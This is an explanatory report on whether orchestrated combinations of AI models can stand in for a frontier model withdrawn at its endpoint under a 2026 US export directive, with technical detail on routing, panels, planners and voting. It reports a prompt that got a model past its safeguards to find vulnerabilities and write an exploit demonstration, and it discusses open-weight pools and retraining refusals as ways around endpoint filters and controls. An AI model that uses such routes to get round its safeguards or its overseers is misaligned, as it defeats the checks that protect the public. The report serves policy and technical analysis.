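# Can several AI models combined match a frontier model without depending on any one provider's controlled access point?

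## What is a controlled endpoint, and what happened when one was shut in June 2026?

An AI model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large calculation that turns a prompt, usually text, into a response. Its abilities depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights and the architecture (the layout of the calculation that uses them) make up the whole model, and anyone with both and enough computing power can run it.

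Most companies that train the strongest models keep the weights to themselves. They run the model on their own or rented computers and sell access through an endpoint, an online access point where a customer's program sends a prompt and receives the answer. The customer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* bases much of its legal argument on this. A model is closed if people can use it only through endpoints that its developer controls or licenses, and open-weight if its developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

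Governments and developers limit the use of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, mainly at the endpoint. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic switched off two such models for all customers worldwide because of a US government order. Within ten days, two other companies were advertising systems that combine several models and, they claimed, perform comparably on some tests. If those claims hold in general, withdrawing a model at its endpoint achieves less than it appears to, and how much less depends on which models are combined.

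### What the operator of an endpoint can do

The operator of a controlled endpoint can check who is asking, filter what they ask, keep records, suspend a user and withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 illustrates most of these powers. The two are versions of the same underlying model, and a customer's identity determined which one they could use. According to its launch post, Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with strict safeguards and reserved Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in a programme called Project Glasswing.

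Separate, smaller AI systems called classifiers do the filtering by monitoring the exchange between user and model. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told of the switch. The same happens with suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests as well, and reported at launch that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

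Anthropic's policy required it to keep all traffic on the two models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud platforms. An attacker can split a harmful project into many requests that each look innocent, and only someone who can review the whole series has a chance of noticing.

These powers work better together than singly. Anthropic expected its filters to fail sometimes, and said it aimed to make jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, slow and costly enough for its staff to spot them, cut off the attack and repair the filter. A universal jailbreak opens a whole class of harmful behaviour at once. Outside testers found none for Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours of a paid bug hunt, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't spot attacks, cut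 them off or repair filters on the copies that other people run.

### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export control directive signed by the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the terms published in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had to obtain a licence before sending either model to any other country or releasing it to a "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, so the directive also applied to foreign nationals inside the country, including some of Anthropic's own employees.

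The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic shut off access for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, although it could filter requests by subject with some precision. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger seems to have been a discovery by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. This bypass would help explain Lutnick's concern if it gave ordinary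 Fable users the capabilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos users.

Anthropic denied that it did. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, described the vulnerabilities as minor, relatively simple and already known. The company added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It also argued that if models were generally recalled over such narrow flaws, new releases would halt across the industry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company's position in an open letter two days later.

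Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after the affair was over, reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. Kimi K2.7 is notable because its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, usually publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models.

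This evidence comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from it, and covers only the behaviour in Amazon's report. It is a strong reply to that report, because if much weaker models do the same thing, the bypass exposed nothing unique to Fable. It cannot show that those models equal Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in general, and Anthropic did not claim that they do. In the same post, the company said Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

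The legal basis was disputed, as were the facts. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export bureau impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately. Lawfare notes that public notice and comment would otherwise cause delay. Lutnick cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another covering exports that risk reaching military intelligence users in listed countries. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for extending the military intelligence rule to every foreign person regardless of country.

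A deeper difficulty is deciding what, if anything, crosses a border when someone abroad uses an endpoint. Handing over the weights would probably count as releasing technology. Sending back an answer is harder to fit under that rule, and in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 the export bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as not an export. The Harvard Law Review essay considers Commerce's best reply, that distillation lets a determined user extract a model's abilities through its answers, so access amounts to release. The essay rejects this reply by analogy with ordinary software. People can also reverse-engineer a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

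A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. In July the head of the export bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that their review had not been required (S&P Global, 2026).

### The return on 1 July

Commerce eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June it dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The terms, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned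 to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained a restricted product, as it had been at launch.

Some web pages give an earlier date for Fable 5's return. *Fable 5 Restored* (2026) announces a return on 18 June, with nationality-based access controls and compulsory identity checks in some jurisdictions. Tech Jacks Solutions dated the return to 19 June, then retracted the story. Its *Earlier Report That the Fable 5 API Had Been Restored* (2026) carries an editor's note that Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on 22 June. Anthropic's account and the Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman agree that the controls were lifted on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's announcement mentions no nationality checks.

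The return did come with conditions, and most of them strengthen the endpoint. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The price is a larger number of false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. The company also promised the government four things:

- earlier access for designated officials to new models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release;
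- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint security research;
- work towards a shared, voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to inform the government of any malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The settlement depends on Anthropic continuing to run the model itself, because a company cannot report malicious use of a model that other people run on their own machines, and the government cannot make it recall those copies.

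### Substitutes within ten days

While the two models were offline, two companies pointed to combinations of other models as an alternative. Both were building on work they had begun before the directive.

OpenRouter sells access to many developers' models through a single interface. Its product Fusion sends one question to several models at once and has another model write a final answer from their replies. Thomas (2026) presented Fusion in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* on 29 May, before Fable 5 was publicly available. A revised version, *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, added comparisons with Fable 5 and, on 14 June, answers to customers' questions. Asked whether Fusion was a drop-in replacement for Fable, Thomas answered "No". He claimed that combined models could match and surpass Fable on the kind of research questions he had tested, but conceded that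 the test contained no long tasks, "which is where Fable shines".

By 22 June, the Japanese company Sakana AI had released Fugu, a language model trained to pass work to other companies' models and assemble the results. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* cites the controls on Fable and Mythos as proof that depending on one supplier is dangerous, and promises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The company says that if one provider restricts access, Fugu sends the work to the others.

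Fugu's design does not fully support that promise. Customers reach Fugu through a single endpoint run by Sakana AI, so they replace dependence on one company with dependence on another, which itself relies on several more. Fugu's set of models did not include Fable 5 or Mythos Preview, the restricted predecessor of Mythos 5, because neither was available to the public. Sakana AI said it planned to add open-weight models in later months. At launch, Fugu spread the risk of losing any single supplier, but it still needed suppliers who agreed to serve it.

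Fusion's dependence is even clearer, because Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer in every combination that Thomas reported in June. The substitutes for Anthropic's withdrawn model therefore relied on another Anthropic model, which was on sale only because the directive had not named it. The highest-scoring combination even included Fable 5 itself.

### Closed, mixed and open pools

A combined system's pool is the set of models it can call. A closed pool contains only closed models, an open pool contains only open-weight models, and a mixed pool contains both. Control depends on whether each part of the system is closed or open-weight, including any model that directs the work, judges the answers or writes the final text. The claim that combined models can replace a frontier model has a different meaning and different consequences for each kind of pool.

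The claim for a closed pool is that customers who lose one model can get comparable work from several others still on sale. Most of the June evidence concerns this kind of pool. It matters a good deal to a business whose software stopped working on a Friday evening, but less to a government worried about misuse, because every request still passes through endpoints whose operators can filter it, record it and refuse the customer. The substitute therefore has its own controls, though they may be looser than those on the model it replaces.

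A system that mixes open-weight and closed models needs fewer companies' consent than an all-closed one, but a provider can still disable it by withdrawing a closed model it can't work without. In OpenRouter's budget combination, two of the three models that answered the question, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are open-weight. The third was Google's closed Gemini 3 Flash, and in the June version Anthropic's Opus 4.8, also closed, wrote the final answer. The combined score doesn't show how well the system would perform without the Google and Anthropic models. Measuring that would require rerunning the test without them.

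The claim for an open pool is that it needs no provider's permission. Many people rent open-weight models from a hosting company, which can refuse a customer as any other operator can. The customer can then switch to another host or, with enough hardware, run the models on their own machines. An open pool may therefore use hosted endpoints without depending on any of them. Online tools such as web search, which OpenRouter gave every model in its test, remain a dependence that a list of models does not show.

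Success with a closed pool has almost no bearing on the open-pool claim. The plainest reason is that a score earned with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the pool reflects the strength of those models as well as the method of combining them. With weaker models, the same method may score much lower, or nearly as high if the method accounts for most of the performance. We can't tell which from the closed pool's score.

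Switching between closed providers protects a customer when providers drop out one at a time, but in June the US government was behind restrictions on two of them within a fortnight. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at Washington's request. Mayer Brown warns that the reasoning behind the Anthropic letter could apply to any company that offers AI-driven cloud products. Sending a request through an intermediary does not necessarily exempt it from the rules. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to look for internal tools, automated agents and outside vendors that might still be routing requests to a suspended model. An order covering the main American developers together would empty most of the closed pools that companies advertised in June, but it would not delete the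 weights of Kimi or DeepSeek models from computers that already hold them.

The last gap concerns safeguards. In OpenRouter's own test, Fable 5's filters blocked 7 of 100 research tasks drawn from fields such as law, medicine and finance. A closed pool of models with similar filters might match a withdrawn model on permitted work and still be useless for the work that prompted the withdrawal. People who run open-weight models themselves face no operator's filter, only the refusals the developer trained into the weights, and they can retrain those weights. A closed pool's results on ordinary research questions are therefore poor evidence of what an open pool could do with dangerous ones.

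If a pool made entirely of open-weight models matched Fable 5 on some kind of work, customers could replace Fable 5 for that work whatever the closed providers did, and a directive addressed to Anthropic could no longer keep that capability from anyone with the necessary hardware. When the controls ended, Isaac Harris, director of the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, told Thomas and colleagues that a process now seemed to exist for American models, but that it remained unclear how Washington would handle equally dangerous capabilities arriving from China with fewer guardrails.

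## How are several models made to work as one?

An orchestrator determines which models in the pool to call, what prompts to send them and which text to return to the customer. It can be ordinary code that follows fixed rules or a language model trained for the task. Either way, the customer uses one endpoint and one model name.

The four common designs are routing, panels, planned workflows, and repeated attempts with a verifier. To compare them, suppose a customer asks for a repair to a small billing program that fails one of its twenty tests. The test shows that the program charged someone twice. This happened because the code that loads the orders sometimes loads the same order twice, although the function that adds up the bill seems the more obvious cause.

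### Routing to one model

A router picks one model and returns that model's answer. If it picks badly, no other model checks the answer. Some routers follow written rules, such as sending all code to a particular model. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes how Fugu instead learns from data which model to pick.

Fugu's orchestrator is built around a pre-trained language model. As the model processes the customer's message, its layers turn the text into lists of numbers called hidden states, which encode the words and their context. A small added layer, the selection head, uses one of these lists to score the workers, which are the models in the pool that could do the job. Fugu turns the scores into probabilities, selects a worker and sends it the billing program. The orchestrator doesn't have to write any text to do this, so choosing adds little delay.

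The construction comes from Trinity, an earlier research system that attaches a selection head to a language model with only 0.6 billion weights (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *TRINITY*). The head has ten outputs, seven for the models in the pool and three for the roles a model can play. A thinker plans, a worker carries out the plan and a verifier checks the result. Each output has one weight for each of the 1,024 numbers in the hidden state, so the head has 10,240 weights. Trinity could therefore use one model to diagnose the billing program, another to repair it and a third to check the repair.

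Fugu drops the roles to save time and treats every selected model as a worker. This may reduce quality somewhat. When Xu and colleagues removed the roles from Trinity, its average score on four benchmarks fell from 70.4 to 67.0.

Xu and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could tell from the hidden states alone, without error, which of the four benchmarks a question came from. The hidden states therefore contain information about the kind of task, which may help explain how so small a head can choose well. But telling mathematics from programming is much easier than predicting which of two models that are both strong at programming will find the fault in the order-loading code.

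#### Training on measured scores

Sakana AI trains Fugu in two stages. The first uses single-step questions with answers that a program can check. Sakana AI ran every worker on every question several times and averaged the rewards. From these averages it built a target, the probability with which the head ought to choose each worker:

$$p_i(j)=\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{s_{i1}/\tau}+e^{s_{i2}/\tau}+\cdots+e^{s_{iK}/\tau}}$$

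Here $i$ is the question's index, $j$ is the worker's index, $s_{ij}$ is that worker's average reward on that question, $K$ is the number of workers, and $e$ is about 2.718. The denominator adds up the same expression for all the workers, so the probabilities sum to 1. This way of turning scores into probabilities is called a softmax. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the target favours the best worker.

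Suppose three workers repair a program like ours in 90%, 60% and 30% of their attempts. With $\tau=0.3$, the target gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With $\tau=0.1$, the best worker gets 0.95 and the others almost nothing. Training the head on these probabilities, rather than only on which worker did best, keeps it from treating a narrow lead as decisive.

Training then adjusts the head to bring its choices closer to the targets. It also adjusts a few numbers inside the language model: the method splits some of the weight matrices into directions and strengths, and changes only the strengths. The quantity that training reduces is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

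$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{D}|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_i\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q_i)\big)$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_i\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q_i)\big)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_i(j)\,\ln\frac{p_i(j)}{\pi_\theta(j\mid q_i)}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $\theta$ is all the numbers being trained, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of questions, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is their number, and $q_i$ is question $i$. The term $\pi_\theta(j\mid q_i)$ is the probability that the head currently gives to worker $j$ on that question, and the dot in the first formula stands for all the workers at once. The divergence is zero when the head's probabilities equal the target's and grows as they differ more. If the head gave our three workers one third each, its divergence from the target of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 would be 0.27.

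#### Searching on whole tasks

A real repair takes many turns of opening files, changing them, running tests and reading errors, and a model that writes excellent single answers may handle tools badly. For the second stage, Sakana AI therefore built complete tasks from sessions in coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex. Fugu chooses a worker at every turn and gets a reward $R$ only at the end, 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it isn't. Training aims to maximise the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R]$, which is the share of tasks Fugu would complete with the settings $\theta$.

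The search for better settings uses an evolutionary method called sep-CMA-ES. In each round it makes $\lambda$ altered copies of the current settings. If $\theta_m$ is the current value of setting number $m$, copy number $k$ has this value instead:

$$\theta_m+\sigma\,d_m\,z_{k,m}$$

The random number $z_{k,m}$ comes from a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of one, and the method draws a fresh one for every setting of every copy. The factor $d_m$ stretches or shrinks the changes to that one setting, and the step size $\sigma$ scales all the changes together. Sakana AI tries each copy on whole tasks, estimates its $J$ from the share it completes, ranks the copies and combines the best $\mu$ of them:

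$$\theta_m^{\text{new}}=\theta_m+\sigma\,d_m\,\big(w_1 z_{(1),m}+w_2 z_{(2),m}+\cdots+w_\mu z_{(\mu),m}\big)$$

The numbers in brackets are ranks, so $z_{(1),m}$ is the random number the best copy had for this setting, $z_{(2),m}$ is the second-best copy's, and so on. The weights $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_\mu$ set how much each copy counts in the average. The settings move in the directions that worked, and the next round starts from the new values.

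Xu and colleagues had compared evolutionary search with other training methods on Trinity. A single score of 0 or 1 at the end of a task gives little information about which choice mattered, and each trained number has only a tiny effect on the outcome. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the effect of every number and adjusts it accordingly, hardly learned and kept choosing among the models almost evenly. On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, REINFORCE scored 25.3%, against 59.2% for training on labelled choices and 61.5% for evolutionary search. In mathematics, evolutionary search beat training on labelled choices by more, 88.0% to 78.6%.

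Fugu chooses a model again at each turn, so it can switch models partway through a task. In a command-line task from the benchmark Terminal Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 fetched two versions of a program and began to merge them. When the merge produced a conflict, Fugu switched to Opus 4.8, which rechecked the earlier work and resolved the conflict. Only one model works at a time, though, and no other model checks its work unless Fugu switches.

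### A panel with a judge and a synthesiser

A panel gives the same question to several models at once. OpenRouter's Fusion uses this design, but Thomas does not recommend it as a replacement for a coding model. He suggests that an ordinary coding model do the routine work and call Fusion for the few questions that justify more time and money. OpenRouter's documentation names this the outer model. Suppose it has read the billing program, cannot tell why the customer was charged twice, and asks Fusion. The following then happens:

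1. Fusion sends the question to every model on the panel in parallel. Each can search the web and fetch pages, and each answers independently.
2. A judge model reads all the answers and lists the points of agreement, the contradictions, the matters that only some answers covered, the insights that only one had, and the gaps that all of them left. If two models blame the billing function and one blames the order-loading code, the judge records the contradiction.
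3. The outer model receives the judge's analysis together with the original answers and writes the repair. In this design it is also the synthesiser.

The judge compares the answers rather than merging them or counting votes, so the lone correct diagnosis still reaches the outer model. However, the judge treats points that most of the panel agrees on as more reliable, which puts that diagnosis at a disadvantage. OpenRouter documents two tools for the panel and judge, web search and page fetching, and neither can run the billing program. The outer model has to run the tests itself to find out which diagnosis is correct, if its other tools allow that.

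Fusion tolerates some failures. If one panel model doesn't respond, the process continues with the others, and the result lists the missing model. If the judge fails, the outer model gets the panel's answers without the judge's analysis. If the whole panel fails, the outer model can still answer alone. Neither the panel nor the judge can call Fusion again, which limits the process to one level. Thomas estimates that a call to Fusion often takes two to three times as long as a standard call.

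The customer can change the synthesiser. In the May tests, Thomas used Gemini 3 Flash to write the budget panel's final answer, before Opus 4.8 replaced it. Sakana AI, a competitor, argues that any system with one fixed synthesiser will struggle to exceed that model's ability on subjects it is weak in. In Fusion, the customer does name the synthesiser before the question arrives, while an orchestrator could choose one to suit the question.

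### A workflow with a plan

Fugu-Ultra, the slower and more thorough of the two models that Sakana AI launched in June, makes that choice as part of a plan. It descends from the Conductor, a language model with 7 billion weights that was trained to divide work among larger models (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*). The Conductor writes its plan as three lists of equal length: which worker takes each step, what instruction that worker gets, and which earlier outputs it may read. In one example from the paper, it instructs one model to devise an algorithm for a counting problem and another, which can read that algorithm, to write the program.

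Fugu-Ultra plans up to five steps in the same way. A plan for the billing program might look like this (the example is invented, but the three workers were in Fugu-Ultra's pool at launch):

| Step | Worker | Subtask | Earlier outputs it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opus 4.8 | Trace how a customer comes to be charged twice | None |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 | Look for causes outside the billing function | None |
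| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Decide which diagnosis explains the failing test | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | GPT-5.5 | Write the repair | Step 3 |
| 5 | Opus 4.8 | Look for cases that the repair breaks and return a corrected program | Step 4 |

The output of the last step goes to the customer. The lists can also express the other designs. A plan with one step is routing, and a plan is a panel when several workers answer independently and another combines their answers. On a trivia question in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, Fugu-Ultra had Gemini combine two independent attempts. On an advanced geometry problem, it gave that job to GPT-5.5.

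#### How the planner learns

Nobody shows the planner what a good plan looks like. It writes plans, the workers carry them out, and each plan earns one of three rewards:

- 0 if the system cannot read the three lists;
- 0.5 if the lists are readable but the final answer is wrong;
- 1 if the final answer is right.

The planner writes several plans for the same question, and the training method, called GRPO, compares their rewards. It computes for each plan $i$ an advantage

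$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the plan's reward, $G$ is the number of plans in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If four plans for the billing program earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.35. The successful plan gets an advantage of about 1.4, the unreadable one about −1.4, and the two readable failures get zero. Once the planner always writes readable lists, every failure falls below the group's mean whenever another plan succeeds, and only the final answer makes a difference.

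Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on only 960 problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning, over 200 rounds. They attribute this to the strength of the workers, which often solve a problem even when the plan is crude, so the small planner has enough successes to learn from. Early plans contained sensible subtasks but no checks. Later ones added checks, planning steps and more specific instructions. The trained Conductor used three steps on average, with fewer for factual questions and more for programming.

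The wording of the instructions seems to matter as well as the choice of workers. A Conductor with 3 billion weights learned to pick the same mix of workers as the 7-billion version but scored lower on programming problems. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the gap to its weaker instructions. A Conductor can also pick itself as a worker. It then receives its earlier plan and the latest result, and either stops or writes a new plan, up to a set number of times. Sakana AI says Fugu can also call itself this way.

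*Fugu blends models task by task* reports that Sakana AI has not disclosed the orchestration recipes, training data, architectures or sizes of its two commercial Fugu models. The Conductor has 7 billion weights, but that may not indicate the size of Fugu-Ultra.

#### Why workers don't see everything

In the original Conductor, workers answered with text. Fugu-Ultra's workers also use tools, so they can open the billing program, edit it and run its tests. The system must record which worker made each tool call and that worker's place in the plan, or a test result could go to the wrong worker.

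Fugu-Ultra also has to control how much workers see of each other's actions. If GPT-5.5 began with a full record of Opus 4.8 searching the billing function, it would probably continue the same search. Sakana AI calls this "orchestration collapse", where the first worker to touch the program determines the approach and later ones add little. Fugu-Ultra therefore hides each worker's tool use from the others within a workflow, except for what the plan passes on. When the customer sends another message after that workflow ends, the next workers get the record of what happened before, so they don't have to reopen every file.

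A case from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software repairs, shows the intended effect. A program called Teleport returned an error when a user added another device for one-time passwords. Opus 4.8 followed the error through the server's code and into a library, but could trace it no further. GPT-5.5 then looked at the problem afresh and found that the server error was only a symptom of a fault on the user's side of the program, where operations running at the same time interfered with each other. Opus used this diagnosis to find the repair. Sakana AI picked this case to illustrate a success, so it doesn't show how often isolation helps or how often it makes workers repeat each other's effort.

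### Repeated attempts and a verifier

When a program has tests, they are a firmer basis for choosing among answers than any model's opinion. In verified sampling, one or more models write many candidate repairs, and software runs the twenty tests on each. The system returns a candidate that passes, or starts another round if none does. Nobody has to predict which model will find the fault in the order-loading code, as long as one of them does and the tests can distinguish a correct repair from a wrong one.

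The attempts can also build on each other. Sakana AI tested this on an old problem in Japanese studies, recovering the reading order of characters scattered across the pages of handwritten letters. A model wrote several versions of a program to predict the order, software scored each version against an expert's reading of 25 pages, and the best versions were changed further in the next round. Sakana AI ran the same search with Fugu-Ultra and with single models writing the program, so an entire orchestrated system can serve as one component of a larger loop. Another Sakana AI method, AB-MCTS, uses several models together in a branching search of this kind.

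Where no test exists, the verifier is often another model. Trinity's verifier role returns either "accept" or "revise", with an optional explanation. If $K$ is the maximum number of turns, $R_k$ the role at turn $k$ and $u_k$ the verdict, Trinity stops at turn

$$\min\{k\le K : R_k=\text{verifier and } u_k=\text{accept}\}$$

It stops at the first acceptance, or at turn $K$ if no verifier accepts. Xu and colleagues set $K$ to five. If no verifier has accepted the answer by then, it still goes to the customer unapproved.

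A verifier of either kind can be wrong. Running a check is more convincing than asking for an opinion, but the check has to test the right thing. A repair that stops the double charge might pass the twenty tests even though it also deletes orders that a customer deliberately placed twice. In a task from Terminal Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 had to set up a server, and its own check indicated that the server was reachable. Opus 4.8 reviewed the work and found that the reply had come from a process left over from another server.

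### Combining models without their weights

None of these designs changes the workers or requires copies of them. The orchestrator sends text, and sometimes images, to each worker's endpoint and uses the replies. Training changes only the orchestrator's own weights, which are fewer than 20,000 numbers in Trinity and the planner model's weights in the Conductor. Workers can have different architectures and come from rival companies, and their weights can remain secret.

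Model merging instead combines the models' weights, for instance by averaging the corresponding numbers of two models, to make a single new model. This requires access to both sets of weights and usually a matching architecture, so nobody outside the companies concerned could merge GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8. Sakana AI worked on merging open models before it turned to orchestration, and Xu and colleagues give closed weights and mismatched architectures as reasons for the change.

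Merging has a compensating advantage for someone worried about losing access. A merged model is a complete set of weights that its owner can run without further permission, whereas an orchestrated system needs access to its worker models for every request.

In some systems, replacing a lost worker is also harder than Sakana AI's description of its pool as "swappable" suggests. Fugu's head has one output for each worker. Removing a model only requires ignoring its output, but adding one requires a new output and measured scores to train it on. Nielsen and colleagues prepared the Conductor for changing pools by training it further on random subsets of its seven workers, and it then worked with only the open models or only the closed ones. Because all of these models had been used in its training, the result supports the claim that such a system can keep working after losing workers, but is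 weaker evidence of how well it can use a new model.

Sakana AI has since changed its pools. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, version 2.0 of Fugu Ultra uses open and specialised models and does not rely on individual proprietary frontier models. Some of the specialised models could still be closed, and the orchestrator still runs behind Sakana AI's endpoint. The company does not yet offer the service in the European Economic Area because of data protection and other EU rules, which shows that an orchestrator's operator can also refuse access.

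### Running the orchestrator yourself

A self-hosted orchestrator removes that operator. The developers of vLLM, open-source software for running language models, added a version of Fusion to their Semantic Router, a program that sits between an application and the models it uses. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* describes a setup in which whoever runs the router chooses the panel, the judge, the rules for calling them and how to handle a model's failure. That person also keeps the record of which models took part, what they answered and how much text they processed.

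Suppose our customer sends the billing program to such a router. The router first estimates features such as the subject and difficulty, then follows its owner's rules to choose a procedure. vLLM's *Micro-Agent* describes several. One, called Confidence, sends the request to a cheap model first and passes it to a stronger one only if the answer scores below a threshold. The score may come from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words or from a separate check. For software repair, another procedure, called Workflows, can assign the roles of planner, patcher, verifier and finaliser. It restricts the planner to approved workers and caps the number of steps, the number of workers running at once and the time allowed.

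vLLM's version of Fusion also handles tools differently from OpenRouter's. The panel and the judge's analysis work with text alone, and only the final call can ask the customer's software to run something. When it asks for the billing tests, the results join the conversation, and the panel can read them in the next round. vLLM thus leaves a single model in charge of actions while the others advise, which makes it easier to follow who changed the program.

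A pool can still include closed models when the customer hosts the router. An example configuration from vLLM uses Google's closed Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and requests to Gemini reach Google's endpoint whether they come from OpenRouter or from a machine in the customer's office. Both recipes that vLLM benchmarked use closed models. Even the hybrid recipe, which includes open models, uses closed ones for the riskier judging, repair and synthesis. The software lets an owner run the whole panel on their own hardware, but the judge and the synthesiser would have to move there too.

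## When can a group of models do better than its best member?

A group of models can match a withdrawn model only if its best member is already as good or the group outperforms that member. Whether the group can outperform its best member depends on how often its members fail on the same questions and whether the system can identify a correct answer when a member produces one.

### The ceiling on routing

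Suppose models A and B take a test of 100 questions. Both solve 55, A alone solves another 15, and B alone solves another 10, so A scores 70 and B scores 65. Neither solves the remaining 20, so a router that sends each question to one of them can score at most 80.

Its choices matter only on the 25 questions that exactly one model solves. If it chooses correctly on a share $q$ of them, it scores

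$$55+25q$$

Always choosing A gives $q=15/25$, or 60%, and a score of 70, so the router must choose correctly on more than 60% of the contested questions to beat A. Tossing a coin would score 67.5 on average, which is worse than using A alone.

*Wavering Oracles* (2026) measured the same gap for a group of locally run models. The best of them scored 78.8%, and a perfect router would have scored 90.3%. A selector that learned from past results reached 79.7%, a gain of 0.9 points out of a possible 11.5. A router can also score below its best member. Sakana AI reports 59.0 for Fugu on SWE-Bench Pro, while Opus 4.8, one of Fugu's workers, has a score of 69.2. Different test conditions may explain part of that difference, because most of the single-model scores come from the models' providers.

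### Voting and shared errors

Three models that are each right 70% of the time can vote. If their errors are independent, so that one model's failure doesn't make another's more likely, the vote succeeds when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.784$$

The group gains 8.4 points over each member. If the three always give the same answer, it gains nothing and scores 70%.

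A majority vote can do better than it would if the models' errors were independent, or worse than if all the models missed the same questions, depending on how the errors overlap. Suppose three models each miss 30 questions out of 100, and the vote needs two right answers. If no two models miss the same question, the vote gets all 100 right. If exactly two models miss each of 45 questions, the vote gets only 55 right, even though at least one model gets each question right.

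A vote also gives a weak model as much say as a strong one. When a model that is right 90% of the time votes with two that are right 60% of the time, again with independent errors, the result is

$$0.9\times0.6^2+0.9\times2\times0.6\times0.4+0.1\times0.6^2=0.792$$

The strong model would do better alone by 10.8 points. The other two would each have to exceed 75% before the vote beat 90%.

Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. Accurate models also shared more errors than inaccurate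 ones, even after the analysis controlled for features such as a shared developer, which reduces the benefit of combining the strongest models. Part of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models will tend to agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

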